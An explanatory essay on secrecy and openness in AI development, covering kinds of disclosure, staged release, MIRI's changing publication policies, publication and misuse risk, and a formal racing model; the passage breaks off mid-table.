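# Secrecy and openness in AI projects, and what each costs in people, money and hardware

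## What can an AI project keep secret, and what does it need from outsiders?

An AI project is open to the extent that it makes its existence, aims, abilities, methods, code, finished model or safety work available to outsiders, and secret to the extent that it deliberately withholds any of these from some audience. Nearly every project does some of both. The choice matters most for groups trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people or better, and for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far.

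A hypothetical team of twenty people has found a new way to train AI models that beats the methods everyone else uses in small trials. To test it at full size, the team needs perhaps thirty more researchers, a large amount of compute (the processing power, chips and electricity used to train and run a model) and a funder to pay for both. Publishing the method would attract applicants and money, but it would also give the method to companies that already own the computers. Keeping it secret would prevent copying, but researchers who would gladly join wouldn't know about the project. The team also has many options between these two, because it can choose what to reveal and to whom.

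### What a project can withhold

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities, goals and governance. He treated each as a separate quantity that can be higher or lower. At the time, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and sometimes released the code. Bostrom pointed out that even the most open laboratory could have gone much further, for example by putting webcams and microphones in its offices so that outsiders could follow research conversations and management meetings.

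In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), who had read Bostrom's paper before its journal publication, sorted its list into technical information, such as research papers, data and source code, and strategic information, such as goals, forecasts, timelines and the membership of ethics boards. The team of twenty could announce that it wants to build AGI, and when it expects to succeed, without revealing its method. Krakovna thought papers and data less dangerous to share than code, because readers of a paper on a neural network often fail to reproduce its results, which depend heavily on the machines used and on settings the researchers tuned by trial. She also suggested that a developer could publish the part of the code that states what the system is optimising for and keep secret the part that does the optimising.

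A bachelor's thesis by Max Reddel (2020), *What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence*, merged these lists and others into eleven aspects. Reddel put a project's existence under organisational goals, since a company that states the goals of each project also reveals that the project exists. Separating existence from goals is useful, however. Reddel mentions X Development, formerly Google X, as a semi-secret research facility, where the public knows that the laboratory exists but little about its research. Start-ups that don't tell the public what they are building are said to be in stealth mode. The term covers both firms that nobody has heard of and firms with a website and a famous founder.

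Neither Bostrom nor Krakovna listed a model's weights separately. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model without paying to train it again. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if the developer does not publish the training data or training code. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires the developer to supply the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model processes), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input.

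Bengio and colleagues arrange access to a model in seven steps:

1. Nobody outside the company can use the model.
2. Outsiders can use it only through a particular application or interface, such as a chatbot app.
3. Programmers can send it requests from their own software.
4. Customers can also fine-tune it, that is, train it further for their own purposes.
5. Anyone can download the weights.
6. Anyone can download the weights, data and code, under a licence that restricts their use.
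7. Anyone can download all of these and use them freely.

They place GPT-5 on the fourth step and Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 on the fifth.

A company can give away its model's weights and still keep much else secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on what they disclose. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all release weights, averaged 30, against about 41 for the whole group. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release open models, averaged 81. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models and what effects that use has. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the questions and the set of companies had changed. Some of the decline was real, since AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but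 not in 2025.

A project can also keep quiet about incidents in which its system fails or someone misuses it, though the law has begun to limit this. Bengio and colleagues note that California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for incident reporting, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers serious-incident reporting by developers of the most advanced models.

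In practice, a project can't always keep one kind of openness separate from another. Bostrom favoured sharing safety techniques as long as this didn't lead to too much openness of other kinds, but it easily could. A team that explains how it keeps its model under control may have to explain how the model works. If a project advertises for experts in one unusual technique, a well-informed rival can infer that the technique is worth investigating.

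### When to tell, and whom

*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) is about tools that fabricate video and speech, but its scheme for releasing research fits AI generally. It divides a release into content, timing and distribution. For timing, researchers can publish at once or on a set date that gives others time to prepare defences. They can also reassess the risk every few months, or wait for an outside event, such as another group replicating the work.

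They can also choose staged release, which means releasing a model in steps, to more people or in stronger versions, while watching for harm. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that writes text. According to Reddel, the company released four versions between February and November, with 124, 355, 774 and 1,500 million parameters. OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), names staged release and internal review as possible ways to keep the benefits of open publication while reducing its risks. The order of the steps matters because a developer can publish weights it has kept private, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

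A developer can distribute its work to the general public, to applicants it approves one by one, to people with clearance for a given level of risk, or to a circle of research groups that trust each other. Whittlestone and Ovadya observed in a companion paper, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019), that researchers already made such choices. Few always published everything another group would need to run the system, and they chose which results to present to which audiences, often for practical or commercial reasons.

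For a project trying to build powerful AI, seven audiences matter:

- **Rivals** can copy a method, or speed up when they learn how far someone else has got. Racing is the situation in which rivals cut safety effort because each wants to finish first, and Bostrom's main long-term worry was that openness about science and code would encourage it.
- **Criminals** can put a model or a technique to harmful use. A risk that arises from the spread of true information is called an information hazard.
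- **Governments** can fund a project, regulate it or take it over. Bostrom remarks that openness about capabilities would make it easier for a government to see when and where to intervene.
- **The public** can welcome the work or oppose it.
- **Recruits** have the skills and working hours that the project lacks.
- **Investors** can pay for staff and computers.
- **Suppliers** sell or rent out the chips and the computing time.

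One organisation can belong to several of these audiences. Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean founded the start-up Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August 2026. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) lists Alphabet among the start-up's investors, and Alphabet's subsidiary Google trains frontier models itself. Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, develops its models on Google's TPU chips, according to Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2025). In both cases, a company that provides essential money or chips also has the staff and computers to use whatever it learns.

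### What the providers have to know

The team of twenty needs specialists, hardware, money and supporters from outside. Supporters here are people who give a project advice, approval or political backing. Each entry in the table is based on the decision that the provider has to make, and contracts or national law may require more.

| Need | What the provider has to know | Is telling the provider privately enough? |
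|---|---|---|
| Specialists | That the project exists and is hiring, what it aims at and what kind of problem they would work on; the method itself can wait until they join | Yes, for people the team already knows of. Others can apply only if they hear of the opening |
| Hardware | How many chips the project wants, for how long, and that it can pay; little or nothing about the method | Usually, since one or a few suppliers can fill the order. They do learn the project's scale |
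| Money | Who is on the team, what the plan will cost and some reason to think it will work | Yes, for a few large funders. An appeal to many small ones has to be public |
| Supporters | What the project is for, who controls it and how it deals with danger | Yes, for a few officials or advisers. Wide support requires public information |

The table lists the method only as something that can wait, or as a possible part of a funder's reason to believe in the plan. The providers mostly need strategic information, in Krakovna's sense, and some evidence of ability. The number of people a project has to tell also depends on what it needs. A single cloud company might supply all the hardware, but hiring thirty researchers takes thirty acceptances and many more conversations with people who don't join.

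### Selective disclosure

Selective disclosure means telling chosen outsiders what the public does not know. It eases the trade-off between keeping secrets and getting outside help, because the project can tell each outsider a different part. The cloud company learns the size of the order, the funder sees the budget and perhaps a demonstration, and the recruit hears about the research problem. Compartmentalisation applies the same principle to staff, giving each person only the information their task requires.

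Safe Superintelligence shows how much a company can keep secret. Reuters, in *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion*, reported its public goal of building AI smarter than people and aligned with human interests, but could add little about the work. The Israeli technology site CTech described a company with no product, no public roadmap and no sign on its Tel Aviv office, which investors nevertheless valued at $32 billion. It had about twenty employees in 2025. According to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by the blogger lennxa in *This Scientist Left OpenAI Last Year*, the company discouraged employees from naming it on LinkedIn, and job candidates left their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks signals, before interviews. Investors and at least one chip supplier evidently learned enough to commit themselves.

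Much of this is known only because people spoke to reporters. The Journal attributed its details to "knowledgeable people" and people close to the company, and Reuters heard about the funding talks from sources who asked for anonymity because the matter was private. The leaks were fairly harmless. The Journal reported that Sutskever had told associates he was not using the methods he had worked on at OpenAI, but not what he was doing instead.

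A leak becomes more likely as more people learn the secret. If each person independently has a 1% chance of passing it on, the chance that all *n* of them keep quiet is 0.99 to the power *n*, or 82% for 20 people, 37% for 100 and 2% for 400. These assumptions are crude, since colleagues influence each other and some people are far more discreet than others, but the numbers of people are realistic. Dean writes that Discovery Loop, which recruited in public, held more than 400 in-person interviews before it had an office. Its team now has 43 members, so it held about ten interviews per member, though some candidates may have had more than one. More than 200 individuals also invested. A secret project hiring on that scale would have to decide how much to tell several hundred people, most of whom would never work for it.

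People can also spread ideas without betraying any confidence, because an employee who leaves without documents still remembers which approaches failed. Bostrom counts the movement of staff and interns between laboratories among the important ways ideas spread.

A private briefing is also harder to check than a public claim. If the team of twenty shows its results to one investor, that investor has to judge them alone or pay an expert, whereas anyone in the field can criticize a published result. Secrecy also hurts the team because, as Bostrom notes, openness lets managers measure their own research against outside standards.

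Selective disclosure works least well for reaching people the project does not know. Dean says Discovery Loop received thousands of applications within 24 hours of its public launch, which a company whose existence was secret could not have received. He does not say how many of the applicants were any good. The company has since begun to share early results selectively, with a small group of companies, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*, while its existence, aims and funding are public. The team of twenty should not expect closely similar results to those of Discovery Loop or Safe Superintelligence, because specialists and investors already knew the founders of both. A team without famous members would probably draw fewer applicants by going public, but it also has fewer people it can approach in private.

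## What did the first groups planning general AI decide, and how did it turn out?

The nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed its mind about openness several times since 2000. It began with a plan for open-source development and dropped it within a year. Later it withheld work it thought might help others build dangerous AI, and in 2018 it began keeping most of its results private by default. It now puts more effort into addressing the public than into research. MIRI has never been a frontier developer, and its budget has stayed below $10 million a year, but its leaders wrote down their reasons for each change.

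### A plan that depended on outsiders

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the plan in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), which he wrote before the organisation existed. By "Singularity" he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than a human's. He wanted to reach it through a seed AI, a program that would start out less capable than a person and redesign itself repeatedly until it was more capable. He aimed for 2010, or 2005 if possible, because he expected weapons based on nanotechnology (machines built molecule by molecule) to threaten human survival soon afterwards.

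Yudkowsky didn't believe a single team with a realistic budget could meet that deadline. He expected such a team to use up its resources on a few simple algorithms and crude versions of its own programming tools. Every good idea would give the same few people more work, whereas in an open project it might attract more programmers. He therefore wanted the core of the AI, which he called Aicore, and a new programming language, Flare, to be open-source like the Linux operating system, so that anyone could read, use and improve the code. He hoped companies would then build products on Aicore, starting with tools that find errors in software, and contribute some of their improvements to the core.

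He also wanted openness as a check on the organisation's directors, who might lose their nerve or meddle with the design when the seed AI was nearly ready. If the code was public and their contracts allowed it, the engineers could leave together and start again elsewhere. To make this easier, he proposed publishing the accounts and even the staff's salaries, and wrote that secrecy "usually serves nobody but the people holding the secret". He thought donors would more readily trust an organisation if they could read its accounts.

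Open code would also weaken the institute's control, since anyone could take a copy and develop it in another direction. Yudkowsky thought the institute could lead only by doing better technical work than its imitators. He also feared that a company might patent an algorithm the project needed, so he suggested a licence under which anyone who built on Aicore would let open-source projects use the resulting inventions.

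He estimated that at least 1,000 people would have to read an article about the Singularity to produce one useful helper. Readers already comfortable with futuristic technology might be about ten times as responsive. At that rate, recruiting the couple of dozen staff he wanted for the institute's first period of growth would take about 24,000 ordinary readers or 2,400 well-chosen ones. He based the estimate on experience with one of his own websites and offered it only as an order of magnitude. Even so, a project that approached people one at a time could hardly have reached that many.

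Yudkowsky tied the organisation's growth to its funding, and called these amounts guesses:

| Funding | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | The legal work of setting up a nonprofit, with no paid staff |
| About $100,000 to $1 million | One or two projects, with at least two full-time developers |
| About $10 million | Development teams, professional writers and someone to recruit volunteers and corporate users |
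| $100 million to $1 billion or more | Fast development, basic research and publicity on a large scale |

He thought about $100,000 would be enough to start, but wanted $300,000 so that the project could survive for three years. He planned to raise the money from foundations and wealthy individuals, particularly in Silicon Valley. He ruled out venture capital because an investor would probably insist on proprietary code, and the project would then have ten full-time developers instead of one full-time developer and a thousand volunteers. With those numbers, the open project gets more done if the average volunteer contributes more than 0.9% of a full-time developer's output, or about 22 minutes of equally productive work a week. The calculation leaves out the time needed to check volunteers' code, which could easily cancel out contributions that small.

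Yudkowsky planned to be much more selective about publicity than about sharing the code. He wanted to reach programmers and technology enthusiasts first, and the general public only if mainstream journalists were about to take up the subject anyway. Magazine articles would give a mild version of the idea and direct interested readers to websites with the rest, but nobody who read further should feel they had been lied to. He hoped the project could finish without ever becoming a "public policy" issue, and considered how it might resist or avoid regulation.

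### Why the institute closed its development

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was first called, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. By April 2001 he had added a note at the top of the plan to tell readers that much of it was obsolete. The institute no longer intended to use open-source development for its AI, and might not need an AI industry either. Instead, a private research team would build the seed AI in three stages. Yudkowsky attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, which suggested that the project might take fewer resources than he had thought. The open strategy would remain a fallback if the problem turned out harder than expected.

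He had valued openness mainly as a source of labour, so it lost most of its value to him once he expected to need less labour. A thousand volunteers are a great help to a project that needs the work of a hundred people, but a project that needs only five, and can hire them privately, can expect to give up little by staying secret.

This rule is weak because it relies on the project's own estimate, made at the beginning, when the team knows least about the work. The fallback would also have taken time. Yudkowsky had allowed one to three years for Flare alone to gain a substantial number of users and a lasting community of programmers. A closed team that discovered in 2005 that it needed outside help would have had to wait for it, and he had planned around a deadline of 2010.

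In his note, he gave resources as the reason for closing the project and did not mention danger. MIRI's later chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), recalled in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the founders first wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what is now called alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the aims its builders intend. From then on, the institute had a second reason for secrecy, regardless of how many people it needed, because a general discovery about intelligence might help someone else build an AI without solving alignment.

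### An open project in the same years

Ben Goertzel, another early advocate of building general AI, moved in the opposite direction. His company Novamente, founded in 2001, kept its software proprietary. In 2008 he released part of the code as the starting point for OpenCog, an open-source project with the same long-term aim. Google paid students to write code for OpenCog through its Summer of Code programme, which gives temporary help only to open-source projects. The Singularity Institute also helped to fund OpenCog, though its own development plans were closed.

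The release therefore brought in both programmers and money. However, summer students need supervision from people who already know the system, and most of them leave when the summer ends. Neither OpenCog nor any closed project of that period has produced general AI, so the comparison can show what openness attracted but not which approach was better for the research.

Also in 2008, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued in his paper *Open Source AI* that a public design would let many people look for errors, make corruption harder and encourage political cooperation over machines much more intelligent than people. His argument would apply even to a project that already had all the staff and money it wanted. But it requires competent people to examine the design before anyone runs it, which publication doesn't guarantee. Hibbard still pointed to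 the paper in December 2020 on *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his page of links and comments, beside a newspaper article about the AI company DeepMind.

### Doubts about the closed institute, 2011–2012

The Singularity Institute itself had a public presence. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that it held a public conference, the Singularity Summit, every year from 2006 to 2012, and gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor. By the time of the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), the Summit drew about 1,000 people. Yudkowsky wrote long series of essays on reasoning for the websites Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, partly to find future researchers. The institute published its aims and arguments but held back work that might be useful for building general AI.

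In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed members of the institute's staff and published his notes. The institute was then spending about $500,000 a year and had received between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. The staff also told him the main employees' salaries, including about $80,000 for Yudkowsky, so the institute was as open about salaries as the original plan had proposed. They said they had no immediate plans for more money, but that a project to build a safe AI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

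Karnofsky accepted many of their premises about the danger of AI, but was unsure whether this was the right team. He saw few achievements that would persuade an outsider, such as patents, commercially useful inventions or publications outside philosophy. The staff replied that they were trying to publish more in academic journals. They were less sure about patents and products, because spreading knowledge generally useful for building AI could work directly against their mission.

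To get round this, he suggested that if they really had unusual insights, they could use them in harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation. They could earn money and prestige there, and test themselves against something other than their own intuitions. The staff broadly disagreed. Later events give some support to their caution, because work in an apparently harmless area did turn out to matter for general AI. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in a 2017 paper about machine translation, though a small nonprofit would probably not have found it first.

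Secrecy only partly explained the missing evidence. The staff told Karnofsky that they had produced little of the evidence he wanted partly because they kept changing direction. For example, they abandoned Flare when Yudkowsky decided that a programming language was the wrong problem to work on. In 2012 Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, and some of his main objections were to its theory of how AI would behave. Publishing more research might have told him more about the team's ability without resolving those objections.

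His interview also included an example of a donor who had not needed research results. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days around San Francisco looking for someone who could refute the institute's arguments, found nobody, and became a donor. Unlike Karnofsky, who wanted proof of competence, Tallinn wanted to know whether the arguments were sound, and the institute could let him examine them without revealing any technical work.

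Recruiting was a more direct problem. In a public discussion with supporters in this period, one participant said that years of popular essays had apparently not brought the institute a single full-time researcher for its central project. A researcher connected with the institute said its two big problems were recruiting and secrecy, the latter because Yudkowsky was reluctant to release work he thought relevant to building general AI. He added that talented mathematicians and programmers were showing more interest, but that the institute barely had a core team or programme for them to join. More openness would have helped them find the work, but the institute also needed to create jobs for them.

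Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in this period, wanted to publish more about the institute's strategy but doubted that it would bring much useful criticism. He expected to learn more from an hour each with two well-informed colleagues than from four hours of writing for strangers, some of whom would only conclude that he sounded crazy. A critic answered that public discussion of the institute's work on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, had attracted interested people, several of whom became research associates. Muehlhauser was judging publication by the quality of the advice it brought in, but it could also bring in people he didn't yet know to ask.

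### The 2018 decision to withhold results by default

After the 2012 Summit, the institute sold the conference and took its present name. It then concentrated on mathematical alignment research and published much of it. In 2017, according to Timelines Wiki, it received large cryptocurrency donations and a grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had grown out of GiveWell. That year it also began a new line of research that involved more engineering. It sought new foundations for AI that would let people understand and direct systems more easily than those made by gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network through many small corrections.

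In MIRI's November 2018 strategy update, Nate Soares (2018), then its executive director, announced that most new results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep them internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. Previously, researchers had needed a reason to withhold a result.

Soares argued that the danger of sharing a discovery depended on what kind it was, and he gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. This makes the result more reliable but doesn't make the computer faster, so an alignment advance of this kind would be safe to share widely. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it, so an advance of that kind might help others build powerful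 AI years later. Since nobody could reliably tell in advance which kind a new idea was, Soares preferred to wait, possibly for a very long time.

He conceded that this danger would be smaller if general AI was already close, because existing methods would produce it before MIRI's ideas could influence them. But his colleagues disagreed about how near it was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if it came soon. AI has since advanced mainly through neural networks, without the new foundations that MIRI was seeking. The danger from publishing that research now looks smaller than a cautious person might have thought in 2018.

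The remaining reasons concerned speed. Soares reported that researchers, himself included, held back from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, in case the ideas proved dangerous to share. They told him that they could think more freely in closed rooms and at closed retreats. Under the new rule they could discuss an idea among themselves first and decide about publication later. They would also save the time spent explaining half-finished work, which he thought few outsiders could use anyway. Soares based the claim about freer thinking on the researchers' own impressions and gave no measurements. People at a retreat also escape meetings and other interruptions, which may explain some of the effect.

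He listed five costs, which he expected to be substantial:

1. **Recruiting:** MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers, and would have fewer trial collaborations in which to judge them.
2. **Other people's progress:** researchers elsewhere could no longer build on its insights as they appeared.
3. **Criticism:** visitors and outside scientists would see less of the work, and so could offer less feedback on it.
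4. **Funding:** prospective donors would have trouble judging whether the research deserved support.
5. **Administration:** keeping secrets would take effort and put a strain on relations with other people.

MIRI planned to work against the first of these. Soares wasn't very worried about the second, and expected MIRI to bear the other three in full. He said these drawbacks were the reason MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 he saw less need for MIRI to do outreach, and money was less of a constraint. This is the rule of 2000 again, except that Yudkowsky closed the project in 2000 because he expected to need less help, while MIRI in 2018 wanted more staff. It could afford secrecy because it had already found donors, during years when it published its arguments and much of its research.

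To keep hiring, MIRI widened its search from an unusual type of mathematician to good programmers, and did not require a doctorate, a background in machine learning or previous research experience. Buck Shlegeris, a staff member, answered questions from interested people and could help some of them take time off to study. Selected programmers could attend a four-and-a-half-day workshop on the risks of AI, where they and MIRI could get to know each other without MIRI revealing its projects. The institute also offered internships, help with moving to Berkeley and flexible salaries, though pay was not its main attraction for researchers. Soares publicly described the style of the research and the questions behind it, including the programming language, Haskell, so applicants could judge whether the work appealed to them without learning any results.

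The policy also allowed exceptions. Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI, agreed with the institute that his research would remain public by default. He thought alignment needed cooperation across the whole field and planned to keep working with people at other organisations, while reviewing his results for possible harm before publishing them. One reply to his announcement explained that a programme needed no special procedure if all its researchers thought it should obviously be public. In another, someone from the LessWrong office warned against accepting secrets lightly, because people who know a secret can find it so hard to avoid revealing it that they stop discussing even non-secret things in public. Soares had included social drawbacks in his list, but this one affects the individual researcher and could last after they leave.

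### What followed

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction so far to concerns about publishing AI research. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the policy was useful, if only because it would generate data about its consequences.

The early data on hiring are hard to interpret. MIRI (2018) aimed to hire ten research staff in 2018 and 2019. By late November 2018 it had added two, and its leaders still considered ten possible but ambitious. MIRI had only just announced the policy, so the announcement can't have caused the low number. Six days after the announcement, MIRI reported that Edward Kmett, a Haskell developer, had joined. It could therefore still attract an experienced engineer, although he and MIRI had presumably been talking for some time.

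Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the research project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. They also felt they were moving too slowly for the time they thought remained. Some staff left, others tried to rescue parts of the work and others turned to new experiments. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI told supporters that it was scaling the research back and looking for approaches more likely to succeed.

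MIRI still had money. Its spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, partly because it moved staff during the pandemic. By December 2020 it had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else, so Open Philanthropy had supplied more than two thirds of the total. MIRI (2024) explained that strong support in 2020 and 2021 and its reduced research ambitions had allowed it to go without a formal fundraiser since 2019. The fourth cost on Soares's list didn't stop the institute from growing. It might have had more effect on an organisation that relied on many small donors or had no large funder already familiar with it.

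MIRI never stopped publishing completely. In 2020 its researchers published new mathematical models of agents and of reasoning under uncertainty, and Hubinger published a comparison of eleven proposals for building safe AI. He also began mentoring two newcomers, Adam Shimi and Mark Xu, who published their work. Cooperation with other laboratories continued where the work was open. For example, MIRI's Scott Garrabrant wrote an essay with Ramana Kumar of DeepMind, which MIRI had recommended in an earlier round-up. MIRI cautioned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

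This does not show that secrecy ruined the 2017 programme, and Soares did not name it among his possible explanations. Lack of outside criticism might have contributed to two of them, because an outsider could have spotted a flaw in the theory or in how the team carried it out. But the problem may have been too hard, and MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals that other people had published. No second team tried the same ideas in the open. MIRI did not publish the technical work when it announced the failure, so outsiders could not examine it to find out what had gone wrong, and the policy produced much less of the data that Clark had hoped for.

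The policy also cannot be credited with preventing harm. MIRI did not announce that it had found anything dangerous, and its programme fell short of its own goals, so it may have produced little that a rival could use. If it did produce a useful idea, secrecy may have kept it from people building more powerful AI, but also from alignment researchers who might have made it work.

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, and in 2023 it put policy and communications ahead of research. According to Bourgon, it did so because its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public and politicians had responded better than the leaders had expected to warnings about human extinction. An article by Yudkowsky in *Time* had been the most-read page on the magazine's website for a week. MIRI's first aim became an international agreement to stop progress towards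 smarter-than-human AI, and its second was to explain its views to a broad audience. In 2000, by contrast, Yudkowsky had hoped to keep the Singularity out of politics altogether, as part of a plan to bring it about quickly.

Bourgon did not mention the 2018 policy as a reason for the change. However, secrecy is much less useful in the new work, since an organisation that wants governments to act has to make its case to them and to voters. At the end of 2024 MIRI was hiring communications specialists and technical AI governance researchers, and had a book for general readers on the way. It had not given up alignment research, and the writer of a dissenting note in Bourgon's update argued that research remained its greater strength. The writer expected more from well-founded technical arguments addressed to government advisers and the leading laboratories than from philosophical ones addressed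 to the public.

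## Does publishing make misuse and dangerous racing more likely?

MIRI kept its results private for fear that someone else would use them to build dangerous AI. Secrecy might stop criminals or hostile governments from misusing a method. It might also stop competitors from using the method to catch up with a careful project, which might otherwise take risks to stay ahead.

### Attackers and defenders

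A published result can help both attackers and the people defending against them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes what determines which side gains more. Attackers gain little if they would have got the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to apply it. Defenders gain a lot if an effective defence exists, they have the means to find it, and it can reach everyone who needs it.

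Publication most helps attackers who can use a technique but couldn't have discovered it. Suppose that 100 criminals could use a new technique if someone published it, that 20 of them would discover it on their own, and that defenders can do nothing until they know about it. If researchers stay silent, 20 criminals use the technique unopposed. If they publish, all 100 have it, but defenders can start work on a countermeasure. A countermeasure that stops 90% of them leaves 10 successful criminals, fewer than if nobody had published, but one that stops half leaves 50, which is more.

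In this example, publication reduces misuse only if the defence stops more than 80% of criminals, the share who would not have found the technique alone. The calculation leaves out the harm criminals do before the defence is ready. It also omits the option of telling only the defenders, which may be better than either silence or publication.

Publishing an ordinary software flaw usually passes this test. Suppose a researcher finds a bug in a web browser that lets a malicious page read the user's passwords. Other people are searching the same browser for bugs, so some attackers may already know about this one. The browser's maker can fix the code and send the update to millions of computers automatically. The researcher can tell the maker first and publish later, and the prospect of publication gives the maker a reason to hurry. Publishing is harder to justify when the flaw is in equipment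 that nobody updates.

AI that imitates voices is much harder to defend against than a software flaw. A criminal can phone an employee in the chief executive's voice and order an urgent payment. This works because people trust familiar voices, and no update can change that habit everywhere. A company can tell its staff to call back on a known number before they pay, but each company has to adopt the rule itself. Software that detects artificial speech may help, although criminals can test their recordings against it. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that the case for disclosing software flaws also applies to their own field.

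Keeping the work secret might still achieve little, because several groups can develop voice imitation independently. A laboratory could also help potential victims by warning them that voices can be faked, while withholding its code, which would mostly help people who want to imitate voices.

Releasing a model's weights lowers the skill an attacker needs, because a working model is easier to use than a research paper. After the US executive order on AI of October 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed the likely effects of leaving open-weight models unregulated. It noted that anyone can remove such a model's safety features or train it further for fraud, disinformation or cyberattacks, and that the developer can't see who is doing so. Releasing the weights also lets more people find and correct the model's faults. But unlike a browser's maker, the developer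 can't force corrections onto existing copies, so criminals who prefer the uncorrected version can keep using it.

### Why a leader might need its lead

Bostrom expected openness to do mostly good in the short term, and misuse was not his main concern. Any number of people can use the same code or idea at once, so giving it away spreads existing techniques at little cost. The medium-term effect is less clear, because a company that can't keep an invention to itself earns less from it and may spend less on research, but researchers who share their results duplicate less of each other's work. Bostrom's best guess was that a laboratory that chose to open up its basic research would speed up progress slightly, and that the faster progress would do more good than harm.

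His long-term concern was AI far more capable than people. He distinguished the control problem, which is how to make such a system do what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get whoever controls it to use it for the common good. Openness makes the control problem harder because it reduces the leading project's advantage over its rivals. If everyone has the same algorithms, competitors differ only in their computers and data, so more of them are close to the leader.

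A leader might need that margin to pause. Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six more months of work after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer that is a year ahead can do this work and still be first, but one that is two months ahead would be overtaken, perhaps by a less careful rival. Similarly, if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times more slowly than the unsafe version, only a developer far ahead of the rest can use it and stay in the lead.

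This argument applies mainly to the final stage of development. Ideas published long before then will have spread anyway, so Bostrom thought a project might start open and become closed later, an approach OpenAI's founders discussed among themselves in 2016. But a project that reserves the right to close can't credibly promise to share its eventual success, and that promise is one of the main attractions of openness.

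The verdict also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want life-saving AI sooner. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations would accept a delay if it reduced the risk of human extinction even slightly.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled the danger of racing mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI. That team's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

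Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When *µ* is small, even a weak team can win by dropping its precautions.

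The model assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. For two teams, the result depends on what they know:

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.** Both choose *s* = *µ*/(2*e*), or 1 if that is lower. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of the rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/2.
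- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), up to 1.
- **Everyone knows both capabilities.** The stronger team wins, with *s* equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to 1.

With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, these rules give the following chances of disaster:

| Capabilities of the two teams | Nobody knows either | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
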